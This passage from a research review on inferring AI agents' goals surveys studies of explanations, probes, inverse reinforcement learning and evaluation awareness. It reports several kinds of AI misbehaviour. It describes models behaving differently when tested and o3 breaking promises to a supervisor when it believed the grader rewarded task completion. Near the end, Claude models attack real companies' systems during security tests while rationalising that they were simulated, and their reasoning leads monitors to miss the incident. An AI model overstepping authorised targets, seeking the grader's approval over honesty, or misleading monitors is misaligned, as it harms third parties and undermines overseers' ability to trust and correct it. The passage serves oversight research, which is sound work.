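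Gyevnar and Towers also discuss tests in which people predict an agent's next subgoal, such as crossing a bridge. These tests suit long tasks, but researchers have no agreed way to determine an agent's true subgoal. Testing people on the overall goal avoids this problem, but requires training a separate agent for each candidate goal. It also rules out explanations that state the goal, since they would give away the answer.

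### Finding the cause of a failure

An overseer may know what an agent is supposed to do and want to know why it failed. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, tested this with a simulated robot that makes coffee from odd ingredients such as lava. The robot had learned a world model, which predicts the next state from the present state and an action. The researchers trained a second model to work backwards:

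$$\Pr(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Pr(s_t \mid s_{t+1}, a_t)$$

Suppose a user wanted the robot to take a different action. The first model predicts what that action would have led to. The second model uses this prediction to reconstruct what the world would have had to look like beforehand for the robot to choose that action. The explanation is a picture of that world, which the user can compare with the real one.

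The researchers moved, removed or blocked an object in each of four scenarios, so that the robot failed or worked inefficiently. All 70 participants saw a video and four snapshots of the robot's attempt, and 37 of them also saw the generated pictures. To identify the cause, participants chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being correct.

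| What the researchers changed | Correct with pictures | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Removed a non-essential object | 27% | 3% |
| Moved an essential object | 86% | 33% |
| Blocked an essential object | 62% | 27% |
| Removed an essential object | 84% | 42% |
| All scenarios | 65% | 27% |

This is a large improvement, and people who saw the pictures took no longer to answer. They also reported more trust in the robot and less mental effort. But the researchers had deliberately trained the robot in a world that never changed. The generated pictures would tend to show that world, so participants could often find the cause by spotting what had changed.

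The pictures would be less helpful for identifying a goal, because the second model would probably draw the warehouse robot's charger in its usual corner whether the robot was seeking the charger or the corner.

#### Letting people choose what to look at

*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets users search recordings of an agent's behaviour. For an agent that drives on a highway, a user can ask for clips in which it starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4. In a first study, 40 people recruited online matched such queries to clips and descriptions well above chance, with about 90% correct on four of the six questions.

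The second study was closer to an overseer's work. The agent drove normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, and then it started trying to hit other cars. Thirteen graduate students had to find what triggered the change. Eight could search for clips, while five had a fixed set of 40 clips selected for importance and variety. Everyone first watched two examples, learned that the agent was trying to collide, and proposed possible triggers, which they then checked using their clips.

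Six of the eight students who could search changed their ideas, and four of those six improved their answers. Four of the eight found the exact trigger, compared with one of the five who had fixed clips. The groups were too small for this difference to mean much by itself, but the students who could search did look for cases that would prove them wrong, such as clips in which the agent was above a car in another lane. One student with fixed clips complained that even 100 videos "wouldn't help me because I need to refute".

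Searching also seemed to help students gauge how confident to be. Amitai and colleagues judged that six of the eight students adjusted their confidence reasonably, four of them downwards. One of the other two became more confident in an answer that was only partly right. The search covers only what the agent has already done, so it can't show what the warehouse robot would do if its charger were moved unless someone has recorded that case.

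### What people assume about a learning agent

People may attribute a goal to an agent before they see any explanation. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) asked nine people to think aloud while watching an agent learn to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes. The researchers' questions did not mention goals, but 23 of the participants' 264 statements were about the agent's goals, such as saying that it wanted to explore or to avoid the ice.

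The observers may have projected some of these goals onto the agent. One inference was that the agent wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although the reward function did not include safety. This was somewhat reasonable, because falling into a hole ends the attempt, so a careful route helps the agent reach the exit. But an observer who believes the agent values safety for its own sake will expect it to be careful even when carelessness would not reduce its reward.

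In a second study, researchers asked 34 people directly about the goals, knowledge, decisions and learning of two simulated robots. The researchers had told the participants each robot's task and rewards, so the answers can't show whether people would have identified the goals on their own. Participants often thought the robots were trying to learn about their surroundings early in training, but hardly ever thought so by the end.

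*Grounding Insight* (2026) examined the same answers for misunderstandings. Observers often took exploration for random behaviour or a lack of goals, and they often misjudged which subgoals the agent put first. An overseer who watches an agent during training could therefore conclude too early that it has no goal.

### Missing a fault while feeling sure

Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, tested similar judgements about language models. They showed people how a model's responses changed during training and asked them to choose the objective behind the change from four options. People were right 39.9% of the time when the examples were selected to be typical and varied. With random examples, they were right 25.5% of the time, no better than guessing.

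People can also miss faults in an agent's work even when they know exactly what it was supposed to do. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people use a coding agent for six programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. They missed it in the other 43, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

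How thoroughly people felt they had checked was a better guide to whether they had found a hidden defect than how confident they were. The 16 people who caught one defect and missed the other rated their thoroughness an average of 0.93 points higher, out of 5, for the one they caught. People also spent longer on tasks in which they found the defect, averaging 10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8 minutes for those in which they missed it.

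A better display may increase confidence without improving judgement. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that listed a task's requirements and the assumptions an agent had made. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final decisions were not meaningfully more accurate.

### A better test for overseers

None of these studies tested whether people notice when an agent trained by reinforcement learning is pursuing a goal that isn't on the list they were given. A study could test this with the CoinRun agent that learned to go right. Participants would see explanations of its behaviour and a list of goals that included the coin but not "go right", so the correct answer would be "none of these". The test should also include agents whose goals are on the list, so that people can't do well by always answering "none of these".

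Chen and colleagues provide some evidence that the list of possible objectives matters, though they tested a program rather than people. The program looked for harmful objectives that training had encouraged in a language model. It found one in 23.5% of trials when restricted to three possible objectives, 44.1% with fifteen, and 58.8% when it could propose its own. A simpler program that could also propose its own objectives found none, so being able to propose them was not enough by itself.

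The test would need a comparison group that watches the agent without an explanation. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a similar comparison in auditing games, where researchers hide a behaviour in a model, have an AI auditor look for it, and compare the auditor's performance with and without a tool. The paper cautions that success with implanted behaviours may not carry over to those that arise naturally. The CoinRun agent avoids this problem because nobody implanted its goal.

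Studies can also measure whether people can correct an agent's wrong goal once they know about it. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), people give a robot arm new demonstrations after being told which feature of the task it has learned incorrectly. The researchers then train a reward function on these demonstrations and measure how well the robot's choices score under the true reward.

Finally, the test should reward people for withholding judgement when the evidence is weak. Players could already pass in the damaged-building game that tested explanations of a robot's plan. Suppose a correct goal earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3, and "I can't tell yet" scores 0. Someone who thinks a goal has probability $p$ should name it only if

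$$p - 3(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{so} \quad p > 0.75$$

Under these rules, the confident answers based on videos in the Ms. Pacman study would have lost an average of about 0.7 points each. After the warehouse robot's step to the left, an overseer choosing between the charger and the shelf could name the charger as the goal, because its probability would be 81%. If the overseer also considered the corner, the charger's probability would be only 45%, and the overseer should wait.

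## Inferring the goals of language-model agents

An overseer can list the places a warehouse robot might be heading for. A language-model agent, in which a large language model chooses the actions, could be pursuing almost anything that one can describe in words, so nobody can list all its possible goals. In other respects it seems easier to understand, because the overseer can read its task in a written prompt, much like a planner's problem file, and many models write out their reasoning before they act.

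But the prompt records only what someone asked for, and training may have left the model with tendencies that conflict with the request. The written reasoning can omit what influenced the model's choice. A language model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

### Navigation with a stated goal

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* starts with a simple task in which GPT-OSS-20B had to reach a goal square on a grid. Each prompt showed the whole grid as text, and the model chose one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open floors to mazes without loops. The researchers ran the model ten times on each of 300 grids and compared every move with the shortest routes.

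The share of optimal moves fell from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest, and from 100% on open floors to 67% in the mazes. The model's choices also varied more from run to run on harder grids. Like the success rates in CoinRun, these scores depend on both the agent's goal and its ability.

Everitt and colleagues (2025) measure goal-directedness by how fully an agent uses its abilities. Suppose the warehouse robot can find a six-move route when it only has to plan one, but takes ten moves when it makes the trip. It could have done better, so the shortfall counts against its goal-directedness. According to the grid-world study, Everitt and colleagues found that goal-directedness in language models is measurably distinct from performance and generalises across tasks.

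The grid-world researchers also changed the grids without making them harder, by reflecting, rotating and transposing them and by swapping the start with the goal. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on the model's behaviour. This is good evidence against a rule like the CoinRun agent's "go right", which a reflected grid would have exposed.

#### A key with nothing to open

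In another set of grids, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key first. It succeeded every time. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key.

Another set of grids had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of runs, compared with 76% on the same grids without a key.

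The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and the task in the prompt did not always suppress this association. An overseer could reasonably write that the model was trying to reach the goal square and had a weak attraction to keys, rather than an equally important goal of collecting them. On the grids without a door, 97% of all moves were optimal, so the 75% describes only a few moves, and some of those would have gone towards the key by chance. When the key was on one of two equally short routes, the model could collect it without making any extra moves.

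#### Maps and plans in the activations

The researchers trained probes on the model's activations just before it began reasoning and again just before it moved. Given the coordinates of a square, a probe predicted whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. With activations from before reasoning, a probe with a small neural network was right about 76% of the time on 11-by-11 grids, while a linear probe was right only 39% of the time. The neural-network probe placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but it was poor at locating walls.

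The researchers could use these maps to check whether a bad move would have been good if the grid had matched the probe's output.

| Grid | Moves that were optimal | Moves that were optimal on the probe's map | Bad moves that the map would justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 by 7 | 97% | 90% | 48% |
| 15 by 15 | 79% | 79% | 60% |
| Few walls | 95% | 89% | 88% |
| Maze | 67% | 66% | 37% |

On average, 58% of the bad moves would have been optimal if the maps were accurate. The researchers conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. Some of this agreement is probably luck. When there are few walls, two of the four directions often lead towards the goal, so many bad moves would be optimal even on a badly wrong map. The 37% in mazes is more convincing because only one move is optimal at each position.

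After reasoning, the accuracy of the maps dropped from 75% to 60%. A different probe, trained to predict the model's next ten moves, got the first move right 42% of the time before reasoning and 66% after. It got all of the first five moves right 7% of the time before reasoning, compared with 0.1% for guessing, and did worse after reasoning. After reasoning, the activations seem to encode less about the layout and the longer plan and more about the next move. An overseer who wants early notice of where the model is going should therefore use the probe before the model reasons, though even then it recovers much less of the plan than the probes for Sokoban did.

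As with Sokoban, the goal never varied, so the probes cannot show what the model would represent if it wanted something else.

### The gap between beliefs and actions

A model can also choose badly when it has the right information. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, measured how often this happens, using the same model on one grid with a key and a door. Probes gave a probability $q(s)$ to each state the model might believe it was in. The researchers also used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate how much the model valued each state, $g(s)$, from the moves it made. If $T(s,a)$ is the state that follows action $a$, the belief-action gap for the chosen action $a_t$ is

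$$\max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\big[g(T(s,a_t))\big]$$

The gap is the value the model gave up by not taking the action that looks best under its apparent beliefs. Over 3,194 decisions, it averaged 0.47 when the researchers made the model move without reasoning and 0.27 after the model reasoned. But the probes recovered the state less accurately after reasoning. On states that were not in their training data, they identified the model's exact square 35% of the time before reasoning and 13% after. Okcu and colleagues infer that reasoning makes the model's actions more consistent with its beliefs without making those beliefs more precise.

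The estimated values predicted only 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for guessing, so some of the measured gap may reflect poor estimates of what the model valued. In three examples that don't depend on these estimates, the model walked into a wall although it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked.

Okcu and colleagues also cut the reasoning short at many points and made the model choose a move. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In 753 decisions, the model stated its choice at an identifiable point in the text. In nearly all of these, the preference had settled earlier, typically 523 tokens (words or parts of words) before the statement, so an overseer who only reads the reasoning learns of the decision late.

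The written reasoning still affects the decision. When the researchers combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another, the model gave the move that matched the reasoning a probability of 60% to 67%, and the move that matched the prompt 13% to 17%. Adding a sentence that endorsed the model's second choice changed its preference every time its confidence was below 70%, and in 63% of cases where its confidence was at least 95%. By contrast, steering the activations towards a chosen move worked in 3.6% of cases, no better than a random edit. Written reasoning therefore helps determine the decision, even though it is an incomplete record of it.

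### Recovering a training objective from text

Inverse reinforcement learning can use longer texts as evidence too. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) treat a prompt as a state and the model's continuation as an action. They trained several small language models to write less toxic text, using a classifier's toxicity score as the reward. They then tried to recover this objective by comparing what each model wrote before and after training.

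For each prompt, let $o^+$ be the trained model's text and $o^-$ the original model's. The inferred reward for a text is $\theta^\top \phi(o)$, where $\phi(o)$ is a list of numbers that a language model computes from the text and $\theta$ is a list of weights. The method assumes that the probability of preferring $o^+$ is

$$P(o^+ \succ o^-) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha\,\theta^\top(\phi(o^+) - \phi(o^-))}}$$

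with a fixed constant $\alpha$. Many different weights fit the same texts, so the method estimates a probability distribution over them and updates it with five batches of data. The distribution narrowed with each batch. The inferred reward ranked 75% of pairs correctly for a model with one billion parameters and 77% for one with eight billion. When the training objective was helpfulness, it ranked about 73% correctly for both sizes.

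A stronger test is to train the original model on the inferred reward. When the reward was inferred from at least two batches, toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward. The reward inferred from only one batch already ranked most pairs correctly, but it was still ambiguous enough that the model trained on it learned to write fragments such as "Edit. And", which are not toxic but not useful either.

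*Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the pairs of texts that the inferred reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. Its method adds a correction for these pairs and requires the preferred text to outscore the other by a larger margin. They report that this method recovers the toxicity objective better than standard methods, and that training on the inferred reward reduces toxicity nearly as much as training on the true reward.

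They also prove that the extra requirements leave fewer possible reward functions, but this theorem is weaker evidence for the method than the training results are. If a reward function ranks a pair correctly by any amount, multiplying all its weights by a large enough number produces the required margin. So unless the weights are limited in size, the requirement mostly excludes rescaled versions of rewards that it still allows.

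Both studies tested their methods on objectives the researchers already knew. That is a sensible way to validate a method, but an overseer would want it to find an objective nobody expected. The inferred reward also depends only on the text. If one model avoids insults because users dislike them and another avoids them because its training penalised them, both could write the same text, and the method would infer the same reward for both.

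### When the model can recognise a test

Two such models might behave differently when nobody is scoring them, but an overseer can only test them by watching and scoring. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, argues that behavioural tests cannot establish that a model is aligned if its behaviour can depend on signs of being tested. This adds to the general limits on inferring goals from behaviour, which apply even to an agent that ignores its observer, because the test itself can change the behaviour.

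The theorem assumes that the tests are finite, that a model's policy can depend on a signal associated with testing, and that two possible models behave identically in all the tests but differently elsewhere. The conclusion that no test result can distinguish the two models follows almost immediately from these assumptions, so the important question is whether such models exist.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates the problem with simulated agents crossing a grid that contains lava. Blue guardrails surround a bridge in all 1,000 test layouts but are present only half the time in later use. One agent always avoids the lava. Another takes the safe path when it sees plenty of guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't. Both failed in about 0.01% of test runs, but in later use the first failed in 0.02% of runs and the second in 48%. The second agent has no concept of a test and responds only to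 the guardrails.

To show that a language model can behave this way, Santos-Grueiro trained one with three billion parameters to give one label when the prompt announced an evaluation and another when it announced normal use. The model chose the right label every time on new questions. When the announcements were reworded, it did so in only 16% of 2,880 cases, mostly because it stopped giving a valid label. The experiment proves that such models are possible, but it isn't evidence that ordinary training produces them, because Santos-Grueiro deliberately trained this one to switch.

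A further result suggests how to design better tests. Let $I$ be the mutual information between what the agent observes and whether it is in a test, which measures how much its observations reveal about being tested. If $V$ is the largest difference that testing can make to the probability of any set of actions, then

$$V \leq \sqrt{2I}$$

If $I$ is 0.005, for example, the probability of a harmful action can differ by at most 10 percentage points between tests and normal use. Tests that closely resemble normal use therefore limit how much a model can hide, but a 10-point difference is still far too large for an action that could cause a catastrophe.

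### Changing what the model believes about its grader

An experimenter can also change the model's beliefs without changing the test. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* to infer whether models follow their users, their developers or their grader, the automated process that scores their outputs. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what users want, a reward-seeking model and a helpful one behave the same way. The experiment distinguishes them, much as moving the coin in CoinRun distinguished two goals.

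Stating the grader's preferences in the prompt would be unreliable, because the model might not believe the statement or might recognise that it was being tested. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the full paper on these experiments, describes a model that sided with users because it thought graders would reward that choice. Instead of relying on the prompt, the researchers trained the models on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that presented the preferences as facts.

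In one case, the documents said that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy of the model learned the opposite. Both copies then did the same programming tasks. If $f$ is the use of list comprehensions, $G$ the grader and $D$ the opposing party, the measure is

$$\text{grader gap} = \mathrm{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \mathrm{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

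A positive gap means that the model tends to follow the grader. The documents have to describe the grader and users as having conflicting preferences, because a model that learned only about the grader's preferences might treat them as the users' preferences too.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. The average grader gap on programming style rose over the run, while the gaps between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

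The researchers then taught the models either that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse. In the test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believing that the grader rewards finishing the task | Believing that the grader rewards honesty |
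|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

An overseer who tested the late version only under the second belief would think it very honest, since its 9% there is lower than either figure for the early version. But the late version's honesty depended far more on what it thought the grader wanted than the early version's did. A similar difference appeared in a task that gave the models an incentive to falsify reports.

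To check the method, the researchers trained three models, each to please a known party. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly found that the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this error to weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader. In another check, the average gap was 86 percentage points in a model that had learned to cheat for reward, compared with 33 in the unmodified model.

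The evidence that reward-seeking grew during o3's training is strong on some tasks and mixed on others. The documents also affected behaviour in unintended ways. With either belief, the early version broke its promise less often than it had before it received any documents, perhaps because they made honesty more prominent. The difference between the two copies' promise-breaking rates is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

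Even a large gap doesn't reveal the model's final goal. The model might value the grader's approval for its own sake or seek it to avoid being modified, and both fit the definition of reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several similar motivations are about as plausible as reward-seeking, or more so, and carry different risks.

### What models were trying to do in real incidents

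Anthropic had to judge the aims of its own models after they gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. Its report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), covers four incidents. In each, the task was to find a piece of secret information in a fictional company's system. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

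In July 2026, Anthropic reported three of the incidents after reviewing 141,006 test runs. At the time, it thought the models had attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of the simulation. By September it considered this explanation too generous, and said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models had written.

The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Its behaviour has several possible explanations, which lead to different expectations.

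| Possible explanation | What one would expect |
|---|---|
| It sincerely believed the systems were simulated | It stops when the evidence shows that they are real |
| It did not care about causing harm | It continues even when told plainly that they are real |
| It carried on because it had already started | A reminder of the rules works at first, then fades |
| It had a goal beyond the exercise | It does things unrelated to the exercise or hides its actions |

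Anthropic first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence. Fresh copies of the model, shown each result from the incident separately, judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said so after only about 1% of its actions. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the bias, because the fresh copies were asked directly and had not read a prompt saying that there was no internet access. A sensible observer who had read that prompt would initially expect a simulation.

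That expectation should weaken as evidence against it builds up. Suppose an observer starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each independent sign is twice as likely if the systems are real than if they are simulated. After seven signs, the odds favour real systems by 128 to 99. Mythos 5 moved in the opposite direction. When Anthropic paused the record at different points and asked about real-world effects, the share of answers acknowledging them peaked at about 88% soon after the model chose its plan, then fell to about 15%.

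Anthropic also edited the record and let the model continue from there. At one point, stronger signs that the system was real raised the share of runs in which the model said the target might be real from 11% to 88%. The model went ahead in about 45% of runs either way, which is hard to reconcile with a sincere mistake. Complete indifference doesn't fit either, because the model always dropped its original plan when told plainly that the system was on the public internet, though in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

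Momentum explains part of the behaviour. The model stopped in 90% of runs when a reminder of the permitted targets came immediately before its next turn, but in 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic found no sign of a goal beyond the exercise or of attempts to escape oversight. It concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had pursued its task recklessly.

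The other models need different descriptions. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised that its surroundings were real. But when Anthropic reran the incident from earlier points, the model usually continued the attack, so the single record made its behaviour look better than it typically was.

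These experiments have limits. The reruns began partway through, when the record already contained harmful actions, and the model might just have continued them. Mythos 5's answers also varied with their expected audience. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the question included a promise of privacy, compared with 13% otherwise. Anthropic was also assessing its own models, though it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

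Anthropic also tested whether new monitors that read a model's reasoning would have caught the incidents. The monitors missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that the systems were simulated and nobody was being harmed.
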